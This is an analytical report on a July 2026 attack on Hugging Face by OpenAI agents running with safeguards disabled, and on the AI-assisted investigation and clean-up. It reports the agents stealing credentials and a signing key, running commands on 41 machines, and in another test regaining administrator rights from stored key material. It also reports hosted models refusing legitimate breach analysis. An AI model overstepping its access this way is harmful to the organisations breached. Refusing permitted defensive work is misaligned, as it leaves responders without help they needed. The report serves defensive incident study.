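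The analysis agents had an advantage that most responders lack, because the defenders obtained some of the attackers' logs during the intrusion, from an outside machine the attackers had used as a base. According to the timeline extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the team reconstructed the actions from these logs and matched them with Hugging Face's own records. Much of the job was therefore to decode and organise a record of the attack, which is easier than finding the attack among ordinary activity, as models had to do in the Cyber Defense Benchmark.

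The record was also incomplete. The disclosure of 16 July called it the full log of the attacker's actions, but the later timeline covers only those that the team "were able to recover". The team decoded most, but not all, of the hidden data.

### The repairs that people made

Hugging Face says its own teams did the clean-up, working around the clock. They closed the two routes the agents had used to get in, both of which involved malicious datasets. They removed the agents from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They then began replacing other credentials as a precaution, and set stricter rules for which programs the clusters would run. The company also reported the breach to the police and brought in outside forensic specialists.

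OpenAI's announcement (2026) gives AI a slightly larger role, crediting Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the activity. But the disclosure is more specific, and it mentions AI only in detection and analysis. It doesn't describe an agent disconnecting a machine or making a repair, so the case is much better evidence about investigation than about remediation.

According to SANS, the team rebuilt about a third of the company's environment. That was sensible because the intruders had spread to eleven machines and set up programs that restarted themselves, so deleting the programs would not have been enough. Hatagale adds that infected machines could fetch the attackers' script again from a public text-sharing site, without a scheduled task or a malicious file on the disk. A search of a disk copy like the ones in SecRespond could have missed this, but rebuilding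 the machine would remove it.

As at the invented shop, the defenders also had to deal with stolen keys. The agents had taken a signing key, which Hugging Face's systems used to prove that an access token was genuine. They could use it to make valid new tokens, so cancelling the old ones would not have kept them out. The defenders had to replace the signing key.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test found signing-key material on OpenAI's own network, where earlier agents had stored it in a readable part of the software store. They used it to make themselves administrators again. They could then create new credentials at any time, so they didn't need a hidden program to keep their access.

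*Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists three measures that worked: replacing credentials on a large scale, rebuilding machines from clean templates, and using AI to reconstruct the timeline. The first two are standard practice. They also reduce the need for a perfect investigation, since a company that replaces every credential doesn't need to know which ones the attacker stole.

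### Why the hosted models refused

Hugging Face began the analysis with leading models, which it accessed through their developers' commercial services, before it used GLM 5.2. The work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the developers' safety systems blocked the requests. Hatagale and noze both identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and Hatagale says they refused a large part of the work.

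According to Hugging Face, the safeguards could not distinguish an analyst investigating a breach from an attacker. An analyst at the invented shop might paste in the attacker's script and ask what it does and which passwords it collects. An attacker whose script had failed could paste in the same text, ask much the same question, and also claim to be investigating a breach.

The attackers faced no such obstacle, because OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure what the models could do. Hugging Face didn't know this when it published its disclosure, and said the attacker might have used a hosted model with its restrictions bypassed or an unrestricted open model. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

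The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran a compressed version, prepared by Nvidia, on its own machines, so no outside company could block a request. This also kept the attackers' data, including working credentials, inside Hugging Face.

Forlini (2026) put the model's origin in the headline, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. The model ran on Hugging Face's machines, so using it did not require sending the evidence to China. The more serious concern is that an open-weight model could have hidden behaviour, such as overlooking certain kinds of malicious code. SANS reports that the team acknowledged it had not checked for this before relying on the model.

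Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an attack. Four days after the disclosure, it published a guide to doing so on its blog, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). The advice is reasonable, but Hugging Face benefits when companies use open models, since hosting them is its business.

Running a large model is expensive for a small company. SANS suggests that most organisations rent computing power from a provider they have approved in advance, and build their tools so that they can swap one model for another. This would be cheaper and reduce the risk of a refusal. But the evidence would then leave the company's machines, so the company would lose one of the two benefits Hugging Face described.

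### Trusted access for defenders

Developers can also relax the restrictions for security teams they trust. OpenAI does this through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which Hugging Face had joined by 21 July, after the intrusion was over. OpenAI said it was helping Hugging Face use OpenAI's models to improve its defences, and encouraged other defenders to apply.

This kind of approval addresses the problem at the invented shop, because the developer would know who was asking before the analyst pasted in the script. It only works if the company applies early enough, since a team that waits until a model refuses has to apply while the attacker is still in its network.

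The programme might not have helped Hugging Face in July even if the company had joined earlier. Hatagale and noze name Anthropic models, and OpenAI's approval would not have changed how those models responded. The team could have switched to an OpenAI model, but it would still have had to send live credentials to an outside company. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how often its models still refuse requests from approved teams. A company that depends on one of these programmes should therefore test it on old attack data first and have another model ready.

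### How much outsiders can confirm

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, whose systems were breached, and OpenAI, whose models caused the breach, so both companies had something at stake. They also worked together on the later accounts, with OpenAI contributing to Hugging Face's report of 27 July.

Hugging Face's first findings are more independent. It had counted more than 17,000 events by 16 July, four days before OpenAI told it where the attack had come from. The later total was about 17,600, so the team had recovered most of the record without OpenAI's help.

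The two investigations matched in several places. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. These matches are good evidence that the AI-assisted investigation had found real traces of the attack.

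The miss rate can't be calculated because OpenAI doesn't say how many credentials it found in those files. The two that Hugging Face had replaced could have been nearly all of them or only a few. OpenAI's report also describes more damage than the first disclosure, which mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The agents had run commands on 41 production machines or programs that processed datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face may have known this by 16 July and left it out, so the difference doesn't show that its analysis agents missed anything.

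Outside reviewers have looked at parts of the case. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help confirm what the models had done on both companies' networks. It also asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. These reviews can test the account of the attack, but their stated aims don't include measuring how well Hugging Face's agents defended against it.

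Hugging Face estimates that AI reduced days of work to hours. This is plausible, because few teams could read 17,000 events by hand in a day, but no second team analysed the same logs without AI for comparison. Ordinary scripts could have done some of the sorting, and the team might have replaced the same credentials and rebuilt the same machines after a slower investigation.

The attackers were also unusual in that they were noisy and left their encryption key behind. Hatagale reports that they made every destructive request to the cloud service in a test mode, which checks whether a command is allowed but does not run it. An intruder who wanted to encrypt the company's files could have done far more harm during the weekend when nobody was paged.

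Hatagale proposes that companies replay the recorded actions on a test system and note which action first triggers an alert. Researchers could extend this by giving the same evidence to two teams, one with analysis agents and one without. If OpenAI supplied a complete list of the credentials its agents had taken, researchers could count how many each team missed.
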